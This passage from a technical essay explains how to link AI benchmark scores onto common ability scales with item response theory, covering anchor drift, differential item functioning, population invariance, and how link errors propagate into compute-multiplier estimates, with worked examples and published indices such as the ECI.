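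Saturation biases the link in the opposite direction. Suppose the older models have an average ability of 2 logits on the anchor and the newer ones 4, but the answer key is wrong on 3% of the items. The groups then score about 85% and 95%, which are only 1.2 logits apart. This makes the new benchmark look 0.8 logits easier than it is, and N comes out too low by a factor of about 2.4. Li and colleagues drop any item that more than 95% of models answer correctly, because such items barely distinguish the models. An anchor needs the same check each time a stronger generation of models is released.

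Anchors that cluster at one level of ability can determine the shift between two scales but not the stretch, or slope. The same is true of a link through a few similar models. Even with scores as spread out as those in Costa's two samples, detecting a 10% error in the slope would take 23 to 31 systems.

Grading can also drift. Many benchmarks use an AI model to grade open-ended answers, and its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader regularly re-grade a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since neither the items nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the grades suggests that the grader has changed, rather than the system under test.

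### Finding the items that have drifted

Analysts usually check anchor items by estimating each item's difficulty separately in the two groups and looking for items whose difficulty has changed relative to the others. Psychometricians call such a change differential item functioning. Suppose three of ten anchor items have leaked and become 1 logit easier for the newer models. Averaging over all ten overstates the newer models' ability by 0.3 logits. Relative to that inflated estimate, the leaked items look 0.7 logits too easy and the other seven look 0.3 logits too hard.

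Purification removes the worst-fitting items and estimates the link again. Removing the three leaked items one at a time reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.22, 0.13 and finally 0. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use a version of this for the Duolingo English Test, whose items change constantly. They remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors up to five times, then fit the link with a method that limits the influence of any remaining outliers. Across four quarters of data, with tens of thousands of items in each, the linked item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data.

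Purification works only if most of the anchor is sound. If six of the ten items had leaked, the four sound ones would fit worst, and removing them would leave an error of a full logit. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that a wrongly chosen anchor can hide drift in some items and make others appear to drift. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes a 13-item exam that two groups of students took in back-to-back sessions. With one item as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups, but only three clearly did with a better anchor.

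The answers alone can't show which items changed in difficulty, because they only reveal how difficult items are relative to each other. Outside evidence can help identify the changed items, such as a comparison with paraphrases or with a few items that have never left the owner's servers. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that contaminated questions were easier and had lower discrimination, so a drop in both difficulty and discrimination is a reason to inspect an item.

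### Carrying the link's error into the multiplier

If the link is off by e logits and the baseline curve rises k logits for each tenfold increase in compute, the point where the technique meets the curve moves by e/k tenfold steps, so the multiplier is off by a factor of 10^(e/k). With an error of 0.3 logits and a slope of 2, that factor is 10^0.15, or about 1.4.

| Link error | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 4 |
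|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 logits | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 logits | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 logits | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The link's error adds to the noise in the scores. In the running example, where N = 3.2, an independent link with a standard error of 0.3 logits raises the error factor from 1.41 to 1.63 and widens the 95% interval from 1.6–6.3 to about 1.2–8.3.

The two errors are often not independent, because the same answers may determine both the link and the scores. Jewsbury and colleagues handle this by estimating the link 200 times, each time from a different plausible set of item parameters, and applying each link to the set it came from. A benchmark developer can similarly resample the anchor items and models, recalculate the link and N each time, and report the spread of N. The developer should resample models from one family together, since they tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

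Errors also build up along a chain of benchmarks. Three successive links, each with an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, have a combined standard error of 0.35 logits, which changes N by a factor of 1.5 at a slope of 2. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones, which made a bad link easier to spot and less damaging. A new benchmark could likewise keep anchors from several predecessors.

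Testing more techniques doesn't reduce the link's error. If a developer compares ten techniques on the new benchmark with the same converted baseline, the link's error affects all ten comparisons equally. When the baseline has a constant slope of 2, a link that is off by 0.3 logits makes the multipliers all too high or all too low by a factor of 1.4. This doesn't change how the techniques rank, but averaging their multipliers doesn't reduce the error either.

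## Checking that the link holds for every kind of model

A link estimated from one group of models can be wrong for another. In the earlier example of reasoning training, switching from one group's link to the other's changed the compute multiplier N from 3.2 to 1.3. A population-invariant link, which is the same for every group, avoids this problem.

### Measuring how far the links differ

The standard measures come from Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. They compare each subgroup's link with the link for everyone. Let e(y) be the old-benchmark equivalent of a score y on the new benchmark, estimated from all the models, and e_c(y) the equivalent estimated from group c alone. The root mean square difference at that score is

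RMSD(y) = √( Σ_c w_c [e_c(y) − e(y)]² ) / σ,

where w_c is the group's share of all the models and σ is the standard deviation of all the models' scores on the old benchmark. An RMSD of 0.15 means that the subgroup links typically differ from the overall link by 15% of a standard deviation. The second measure, REMSD, summarizes the whole scale in one number by averaging the squared differences over all the models' scores before taking the root.

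Testing programmes compare these values with a "difference that matters". For scores reported as whole numbers, this is usually half a point, since rounding hides smaller differences. Compute multipliers have no such threshold, so the developer must decide how large an error in N is acceptable. If the baseline curve rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, accepting an error of a factor of 1.25 in N gives a threshold of 0.19 logits.

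Suppose 20 models took both benchmarks, with these average scores in logits:

| Group | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models without reasoning training | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 smaller models with reasoning training | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| All 20 models | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

Within each group, the scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 1, so each link just adds a constant. Each group's link differs from the overall link by 0.4 logits at every score. Dividing this difference by 1.02, the standard deviation for all 20 models, gives 0.39 for both RMSD and REMSD, about twice the threshold. Using the overall link for a model from either group would make N wrong by a factor of 1.6.

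Dorans and Holland showed that when the links are parallel lines, as they are here, their measure depends only on the gaps between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. For two groups, it is √(w(1 − w)) times the difference between the gap on one test and the gap on the other, where w is one group's share of the models. The models with reasoning training are 0.39 standard deviations behind the others on the old benchmark and 0.39 ahead on the new one, so the gaps differ by 0.78. Each group has half the models, so the measure is 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 again.

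The factor √(w(1 − w)) makes both measures insensitive to small groups. If only 2 of 50 models had reasoning training, REMSD would be 0.16, below the threshold, but the overall link would still be off by 0.77 logits for those two models, enough to change N by a factor of 2.4. A developer with a new technique usually has only a few models that use it, so it is better to compare the two groups' links directly.

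### What happens with exams

The link between two forms of one exam can be nearly invariant across groups. *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures* (von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen, 2008) compared the links for men and women on a 40-question professional licensure exam. About 5,400 candidates took each form. RMSD was at most 0.05 at any score, below the threshold of 0.07, and REMSD was 0.01.

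Even with this many candidates, the result was not conclusive at every score, because the standard error of RMSD was as high as 0.10 at some scores and the 95% confidence interval extended past the threshold at most of them. In smaller samples, the standard error of REMSD was 0.10 with 500 candidates, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 2,500.

The check can be more precise with AI models because the same model can take both benchmarks. If ten models from each group take both, and their scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 within each group, the difference between the two groups' links has a standard error of about 0.14 logits. The gap of 0.8 logits in the example would be obvious, but a gap of 0.2 would be easy to miss.

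Huh and Lee note in *Group Invariance in Concordance* that a link between tests with different content is less likely to be the same for every group. The link between the ACT and the SAT differs for men and women. Moses attributes this largely to mathematics, which made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score in that comparison. A group that is relatively strong in mathematics does better on the SAT than the overall link predicts.

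The link between two tests can differ from group to group even when their scores are highly correlated. Moses describes attempts to link American states' school tests through the average scores of school districts. The links differed from state to state even where the districts' averages on the two tests correlated at 0.98 or higher.

Links can also agree over part of the scale and differ elsewhere. In *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress*, Linn and Kiplinger linked state mathematics tests for eighth-graders to the national assessment. In the two states that recorded students' gender, the links for boys and girls were similar at low scores but diverged at high ones. A developer should therefore check the link near the technique's score, which is often at the top of the range, as well as on average.

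### Finding the items responsible

If two groups need different links, the next step is to find the items with differential item functioning (DIF), which are harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A difference in raw success rates isn't enough to show DIF, because a stronger group does better on most items.

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test takers into bands by total score and compares the odds of success within each band. Suppose 80 models answer one item, 40 of them with the technique:

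| Score band | With the technique (right/wrong) | Without it (right/wrong) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 15/5 | 10/10 | 3.0 |
| Higher | 18/2 | 16/4 | 2.25 |

The test combines the bands into a single odds ratio,

α = Σ(A·D/n) / Σ(B·C/n),

where A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers with the technique, C and D are the same numbers without it, and n is the number of models in the band. Here α is 5.55/2.05, or 2.7. Its logarithm is 1.0, so the item is about 1 logit easier for models with the technique than for other models with similar total scores.

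Logistic regression uses the total score s directly instead of dividing it into bands:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg,

where g is 1 for models with the technique and 0 for the rest. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item favours one group by the same amount at every score. If β₃ also differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss an item that favours one group at low scores and the other at high scores, because the two effects cancel out.

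IRT-based tests fit an item's response curve twice, first with one curve for both groups and then with a separate curve for each. If the second fit is much better, the item has DIF. These tests match models on estimated ability rather than total score, but they need sound anchor items and usually a larger sample.

All three methods need more models than most developers have. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two groups of n models has a standard error of about 2√(2/n) logits, or 0.9 logits with ten models in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-logit difference requires about 63 models per group, and a half-logit difference requires about 250 per group. Testing 500 items at the usual 5% level would also produce about 25 false positives even if no item had DIF.

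*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10 million answers from 444 models. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so even the datasets with the most models can reveal only large differences on single items. Testing a whole category of items is more practical, because averaging over 100 items reduces the noise from individual answers by a factor of ten.

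### A technique splits models into two populations

Exam programmes usually check invariance across groups such as men and women. For a compute multiplier, the most important groups are models without the technique, which are used to fit the baseline curve, and models with it, which are used to measure the technique's score. Saying that a technique is worth N times the compute implies that a model with it performs like a baseline model trained with N times as much compute.

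If a technique is worth N times more compute on a whole benchmark, it should also be worth N times more compute on each kind of item in it. If the technique's gains vary across items in a different pattern from the gains from extra compute, no baseline model matches it on all of them, so there is no single multiplier.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge items, and the baseline scores 50% on each type. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 logits on both types. The technique adds 1 logit on the reasoning items and nothing on the knowledge items.

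On the reasoning items, the technique raises the score to 73.1%. Reaching that score with extra compute alone would take half of a tenfold increase on the log scale, so N is 10^0.5, or 3.2. On the knowledge items, the score stays at 50%, so N is 1. The score on the whole benchmark is the average of the two, 61.6%. That is 0.47 logits above the baseline, which equals 0.235 of a tenfold increase on the log scale, so N is 10^0.235, or 1.7.

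The last figure depends on the mixture of items:

| Share of reasoning items | Score with the technique | N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 54.6% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 68.5% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 73.1% | 3.2 |

Each multiplier is correct for its own benchmark, and a developer could get any value from 1 to 3.2 by choosing the items.

The multiplier for the mixture, N, also falls as models grow. On the half-and-half benchmark, N is 1.9 where the baseline scores 12%, 1.7 where it scores 50% and 1.6 where it scores 88%. The technique's value on each kind of item stays constant as models grow. The apparent decline comes from averaging percentages, because a one-logit gain adds fewer percentage points near the ceiling.

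#### Why baseline models cannot reveal the problem

Suppose the old benchmark has 20% reasoning items and the new one has 50%. Every baseline model gets the same score on both, because compute improves both kinds of items equally. The benchmarks are perfectly correlated, and the link appears to require no conversion.

But the model with the technique scores 61.6% on the new benchmark and would score 54.6% on the old one. A developer who used the baseline models' link would report N = 1.7 for the old benchmark, when the correct value is 1.2. Adding more baseline models would only make the wrong conversion look more certain. The developer has to run at least one model with the technique on both benchmarks.

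Equating can work even when each benchmark measures two abilities. Dorans et al. (2014) explain in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* that the items don't all have to measure a single dimension. The two scores only have to measure the same dimension, which can be a complex mixture. Two benchmarks that both had 50% reasoning items of similar difficulty would give the same N for this technique, although that N would still be an average of two different effects.

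#### A check that needs only two models

A developer can look for such a split by comparing the technique's model with a baseline model that has the same total score. In the example, a baseline model with 1.7 times the compute also scores 61.6% in total, and it scores 61.6% on each half. The technique's model scores 73.1% on one half and 50% on the other. Its gap between the halves is therefore 23 points larger than the baseline's. With 250 items in each half, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so two models are enough to detect it.

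Two models can have different profiles for reasons unrelated to the technique, though. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models, on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks. They differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. The developer should also compare several baseline models with each other to see how much their profiles normally vary. It also helps to choose the categories before looking at the results, since some way of dividing the items will almost always show a difference.

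### Preparation for the test

Training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks can create the same kind of split. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish this from leaks of the test questions. A developer might legitimately train a model on many multiple-choice questions, and the model would then do better on a multiple-choice exam than its general ability suggests.

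Researchers compared more than 50 base models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and GSM8K. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored significantly higher. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data and tested them again, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

A compute multiplier calculated from the first set of scores would show a substantial gain for the newer recipes, while one calculated from the second set would be close to 1. The first figure isn't necessarily wrong, since users who don't fine-tune a model benefit from its preparation. But preparation for multiple-choice mathematics may not help on another task, whereas extra compute probably would. Giving the baseline and the technique the same preparation is a reasonable way to test a developer's claim of general improvement.

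### Differences between model families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks, and worked in four steps:

1. Divide the accounts that published the models into two halves, so that no account's models influence the choice of items used to score them.
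2. Use one half to estimate how much easier each item is for each family than the models' abilities predict.
3. Among items of similar topic and difficulty, keep the 50% with the smallest differences between families, and weight them to preserve the benchmark's original balance.
4. Score the other half's models on these items, and compare the result with 1,000 random selections of the same size and balance.

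The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped on low-DIF items | Close pairs that swapped on random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
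| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of items often decides which of two closely matched models scores higher. Close pairs within one family also swapped order more often than on random items, so differences between families don't explain the whole effect. No family gained on every benchmark when the items changed.

For compute multipliers, this matters mostly when the claimed gain is small. If the baseline curve rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a lead of one percentage point is a compute multiplier of 1.05 at a score of 50% and 1.14 at 90%. A different selection of items could easily reverse such a small lead, but these swaps are not evidence against a multiplier of 10.

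The study probably understates the problem for links on a single ability scale. Zheng and Yang allowed 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, so a family that is better at mathematics can have higher mathematical ability in their model without showing any DIF. A one-dimensional link cannot represent that difference.

The DIF was partly reproducible. Of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the data, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Two AI annotators labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items without DIF, but no broad feature reliably distinguished the two groups. A developer is therefore unlikely to be able to tell which questions will favour a particular family by reading them.

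### The same items in another language

Translation is a useful test of how stable items are, because the intended content stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 on MMLU questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study compared languages rather than kinds of model.

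The quarter of items with the most stable difficulty served as each language's anchor to English. Some items still showed DIF after this correction for overall difficulty, so the instability came from particular items and not just from some languages being harder overall. Item difficulty rankings correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Difficulty was still the most stable property of the items. In the mathematics test, agreement between the languages on difficulty was 0.54 in the Rasch model, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on discrimination was only about 0.18 in the models that estimate it. This is another reason to prefer the Rasch model when linking with limited data.

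Developers therefore can't treat a translated benchmark as another form of the original. If a technique is worth three times the compute on English mathematics problems, they need to test it again before claiming the same for Telugu problems.

### Specialised models and the case for a single ability

Developers also specialise in different kinds of work. Ho and colleagues used a single ability estimate for each model to predict its scores on many benchmarks, then looked at the errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on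 images.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was general capability. He named the second "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, but less well on vision and advanced mathematics.

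The main evidence for a single ability scale is that benchmark scores are strongly correlated even across fields. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, using pairs with at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within the same field and 0.68 across different fields. If mathematics scores correlate with coding scores almost as closely as with other mathematics scores, a single scale seems reasonable.

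Part of this correlation comes from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with results from a long period correlate more strongly. Suppose a model's ability in each field is the sum of a general trend, with a standard deviation of 2 logits across generations, and a separate strength in that field, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The correlation between two fields is then 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8, across all the models, but zero among models of the same generation.

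This makes the correlation a poor guide to comparisons between current models, and an even poorer guide to the effect of a technique. Across generations, developers increase compute, improve data and change training methods at the same time, so most abilities rise together, but a single technique may improve only one of them.

The correlations make a single multiplier more plausible for techniques that act much like extra compute. A better optimizer, for example, may help a model learn everything in its training data somewhat faster. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, or fine-tuning on one type of task, it is safer to assume that N differs between categories until the data show otherwise.

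### Reporting the result

The simplest way to handle a split is to calculate N separately for each category of items. In the example with 250 items per half, noise in the technique's scores gives each multiplier an error factor of about 1.2, so 3.2 and 1.0 are clearly different. The developer should report both multipliers and, if they also give a combined figure, each category's share of the benchmark. If the multipliers agree within their errors, one number fairly summarizes those categories.

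People outside the company can do the same only if they have the model's answers to individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers should routinely publish these answers along with the test conditions. Nobody can tell from a benchmark average alone whether a technique is worth 1.7 times the compute on every item, or 3.2 times on half the items with no gain on the rest.

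## Putting many benchmarks on one ability scale

A scaling curve that covers many years of progress has to link several benchmarks. WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, can separate weak language models, but those models score near zero on FrontierMath, and models that do well on FrontierMath score close to the ceiling on WinoGrande. Researchers can fit a single statistical model to all the available scores instead of linking benchmarks one pair at a time. The fit jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

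### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, call their version of this a "Rosetta Stone" for benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. Here C is the model's capability, not its training compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter item response curve with a whole benchmark in place of an item, so a model scores 50% where C equals D. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so α is high.

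Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The fitting software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

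Like any IRT scale, this one has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each additional unit of capability then multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by about 2.7. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Using a different benchmark as the reference made little difference to the estimates.

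### Shared models do the linking

Suppose four models have these scores on an easy benchmark A and a harder benchmark B:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | – | 73% |

If A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the first three models' capabilities equal the logits of their scores on A, which are 0, 2 and 3. From model 2 to model 3, capability rises by 1 and the logit of the score on B rises from −1 to 0, so B has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. Model 4's score on B has a logit of 1, so its capability is 4. It is therefore 4 units ahead of model 1, although the two models have no benchmark in common.

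Both shared models are necessary. Without model 3, B's slope would be unknown, and a slope of 0.5 would fit just as well. That would put B's difficulty at 4 and model 4's capability at 6.

In the real data, many such chains connect the same two models and never agree exactly, so the fit is a compromise between them. It estimates 253 free values from the 1,324 scores, about five scores per value.

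### How well it predicts, and where it fails

The fitted formula explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The typical error is about 10 percentage points. Some of that error comes from models that specialize in one kind of work, which a single capability number cannot represent. Some also arises because many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses and prompts.

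The estimated trend is fairly stable. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the fit 100 times with some benchmarks randomly removed, the yearly rise was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits.

Estimates for new benchmarks are much less reliable, because nearly all the scores are close to the floor. Suppose two models that are 0.5 units apart score 2% and 4% on a new benchmark. The formula gives a slope of 1.4 and puts the benchmark's difficulty 2.7 units above the weaker model. If the second score had been 3%, the difficulty would have been 4.7 units above the weaker model. A change of one percentage point in one score therefore moves the difficulty estimate by 2 units, almost twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty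 of the newest benchmarks.

The weighting is also arbitrary. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but each model's average on it counts as one score, the same as an average over a few dozen questions. Splitting MMLU into two similar halves and listing them separately would double its influence on the results without adding any information. Fitting individual questions would avoid this and let researchers look for questions that favor particular models. Ho and colleagues used averages because models' answers to individual questions are not available for many benchmarks.

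### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is the same, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different, Bayesian method of fitting it. This method produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability, and the published score is the mean of that range.

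The new method also gives more weight to errors near the ends of the scale. Least squares treats a 5-point miss as equally serious at 50% and at 95%. The ECI assumes that scores scatter around their expected value μ with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is the benchmark's scatter at 50%. If s is 10 points, the scatter at 95% is only 4.4 points, so a 5-point miss there has more influence on the fit. To be included, a model also needs at least four normalized scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models with scores only on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them.

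Two models set the ECI's origin and unit: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. What a point means on a particular benchmark depends on the slope. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
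| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | over 99% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in November. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June with 162.5.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score, and Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Intervals are wider for models far from the two reference models. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. The intervals assume the formula is right, so they do not account for the possibility that a different response curve would fit better.

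According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, each update to the index fits all the data together, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. The scores in a scaling curve should therefore all come from one version of the index.

### Reducing the weight of near-duplicate benchmarks

*Balance of Benchmarks* addresses the problem of arbitrary weights. It uses 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. Each benchmark has a response curve Φ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability and Φ is the S-shaped probit curve.

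To find near-duplicates, the researchers used a language model to turn each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, then measured the distance d between every pair of descriptions. The similarity of two benchmarks is e^(−d²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. Two identical benchmarks each have a weight of 1/2, so together they count as one. If their similarity is 0.5, each has a weight of 1/1.5, so together they count as 1.33 benchmarks.

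The choice of benchmark weights could change a compute multiplier. Suppose a list contains four nearly identical mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, and a technique adds 1 logit in mathematics and nothing in coding. With equal weights, the average gain is 0.8 logits. If the four mathematics benchmarks together get the same weight as the coding benchmark, the average gain is 0.5 logits. On a baseline curve that rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, these gains correspond to N = 2.5 and N = 1.8.

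The new weights made the ranking less sensitive to duplicate benchmarks. When the researchers added copies of existing benchmarks to the list, models moved by an average of 0.63 places with the new weights and 1.95 places with equal weights. The new weights did not measurably improve predictions, though. When the researchers hid whole families of related benchmarks and used the estimated abilities to predict the models' order on them, the two weighting schemes were almost equally accurate.

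For models with at least three scores on a curated list of ten benchmarks, expanding the list to all available ones raised the average rank correlation with the hidden results from 0.804 to 0.839.

The first version of the weighting failed when models had scores on different benchmarks. If two copies of a benchmark each have a weight of one half, their total weight is 1, as intended, for a model with scores on both, but only one half for a model with a score on one. This could make the ranking less stable than equal weights would. The researchers fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on.

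These tests all check the order of the models but not the distances between them, and a compute multiplier usually requires those distances to be right.

### The US government's scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) built an ability scale from results on individual tasks for its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It used the Rasch model, in which every task has the same discrimination, and fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted these five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, so a benchmark's influence did not depend on how many tasks it had. It also controlled the harnesses and token budgets used in the tests.

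A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving any given task (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are 14 times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

| Model | CAISI score (95% interval) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) |
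| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The two models also score similarly on the ECI, at 149.2 for DeepSeek and 150 for GPT-5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months. CAISI's result deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that are not public. The ECI scores support that result less than they seem to, because the two scales share some benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

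On CAISI's scale, the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6, while on the ECI it is smaller. Noise in the ECI scores could account for this, but even with perfect data, the gaps might rank differently on the two scales.

### Are equal steps on the scale equal gains?

Epoch AI's FAQ describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but benchmark scores cannot establish that it is.

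Suppose we replace every capability C with c = e^C and every difficulty D with d = e^D. If we also replace the logistic curve with

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α),

all the predicted scores stay the same. For example, three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale have 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 on the old scale, both versions predict scores of 27%, 50% and 73%. The old scale shows two equal steps, while on the new scale the second step is nearly three times the first. The frontier's steady rise of 0.55 units a year becomes exponential growth of 73% a year. The scores fit both descriptions equally well.

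Any other increasing transformation works too, as long as the response curves change to match. Frederic Lord made this point about the ability scales of exams in 1975. In the terms the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946, the scores support an ordinal scale, which ranks models. An interval scale, on which equal intervals represent equal differences in ability, requires an extra assumption about the curve.

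Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve and that only its position and slope vary. This assumption rules out transformations such as e^C, but the data give it little support. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve. But the two curves imply different distances in ability. Going from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% on a single benchmark takes three equal steps with the logistic curve, whereas with the straight line the second and third steps are 0.65 and 0.31 times as long as the first.

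Even if every curve is logistic, changes in the slopes can largely offset a change of unit partway up the scale. Suppose we double all the distances above some point and halve the slope of every benchmark above it. For a model and a benchmark that are both above the point, C − D doubles and α halves, so the predicted score is unchanged. Predictions change only when the model is on one side of the point and the benchmark is on the other. If a model is 1 unit above the point and a benchmark with a slope of 1 is 1 unit below it, the predicted score goes from 88% to 95%. With typical errors of 10 points, it would take many such scores to tell the two scales apart. The ECI's fitting method settles much of the question by assumption, because it pulls the slopes of all the benchmarks toward a common value.

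This matters for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of improvement nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. More than half of their benchmarks date from 2024 or later. If the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than the fit allows for, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in benchmarks. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the change is real, although METR's test also combines different sets of short and long tasks. In simulations without any acceleration, the method for detecting accelerations still reported one 38% of the time.

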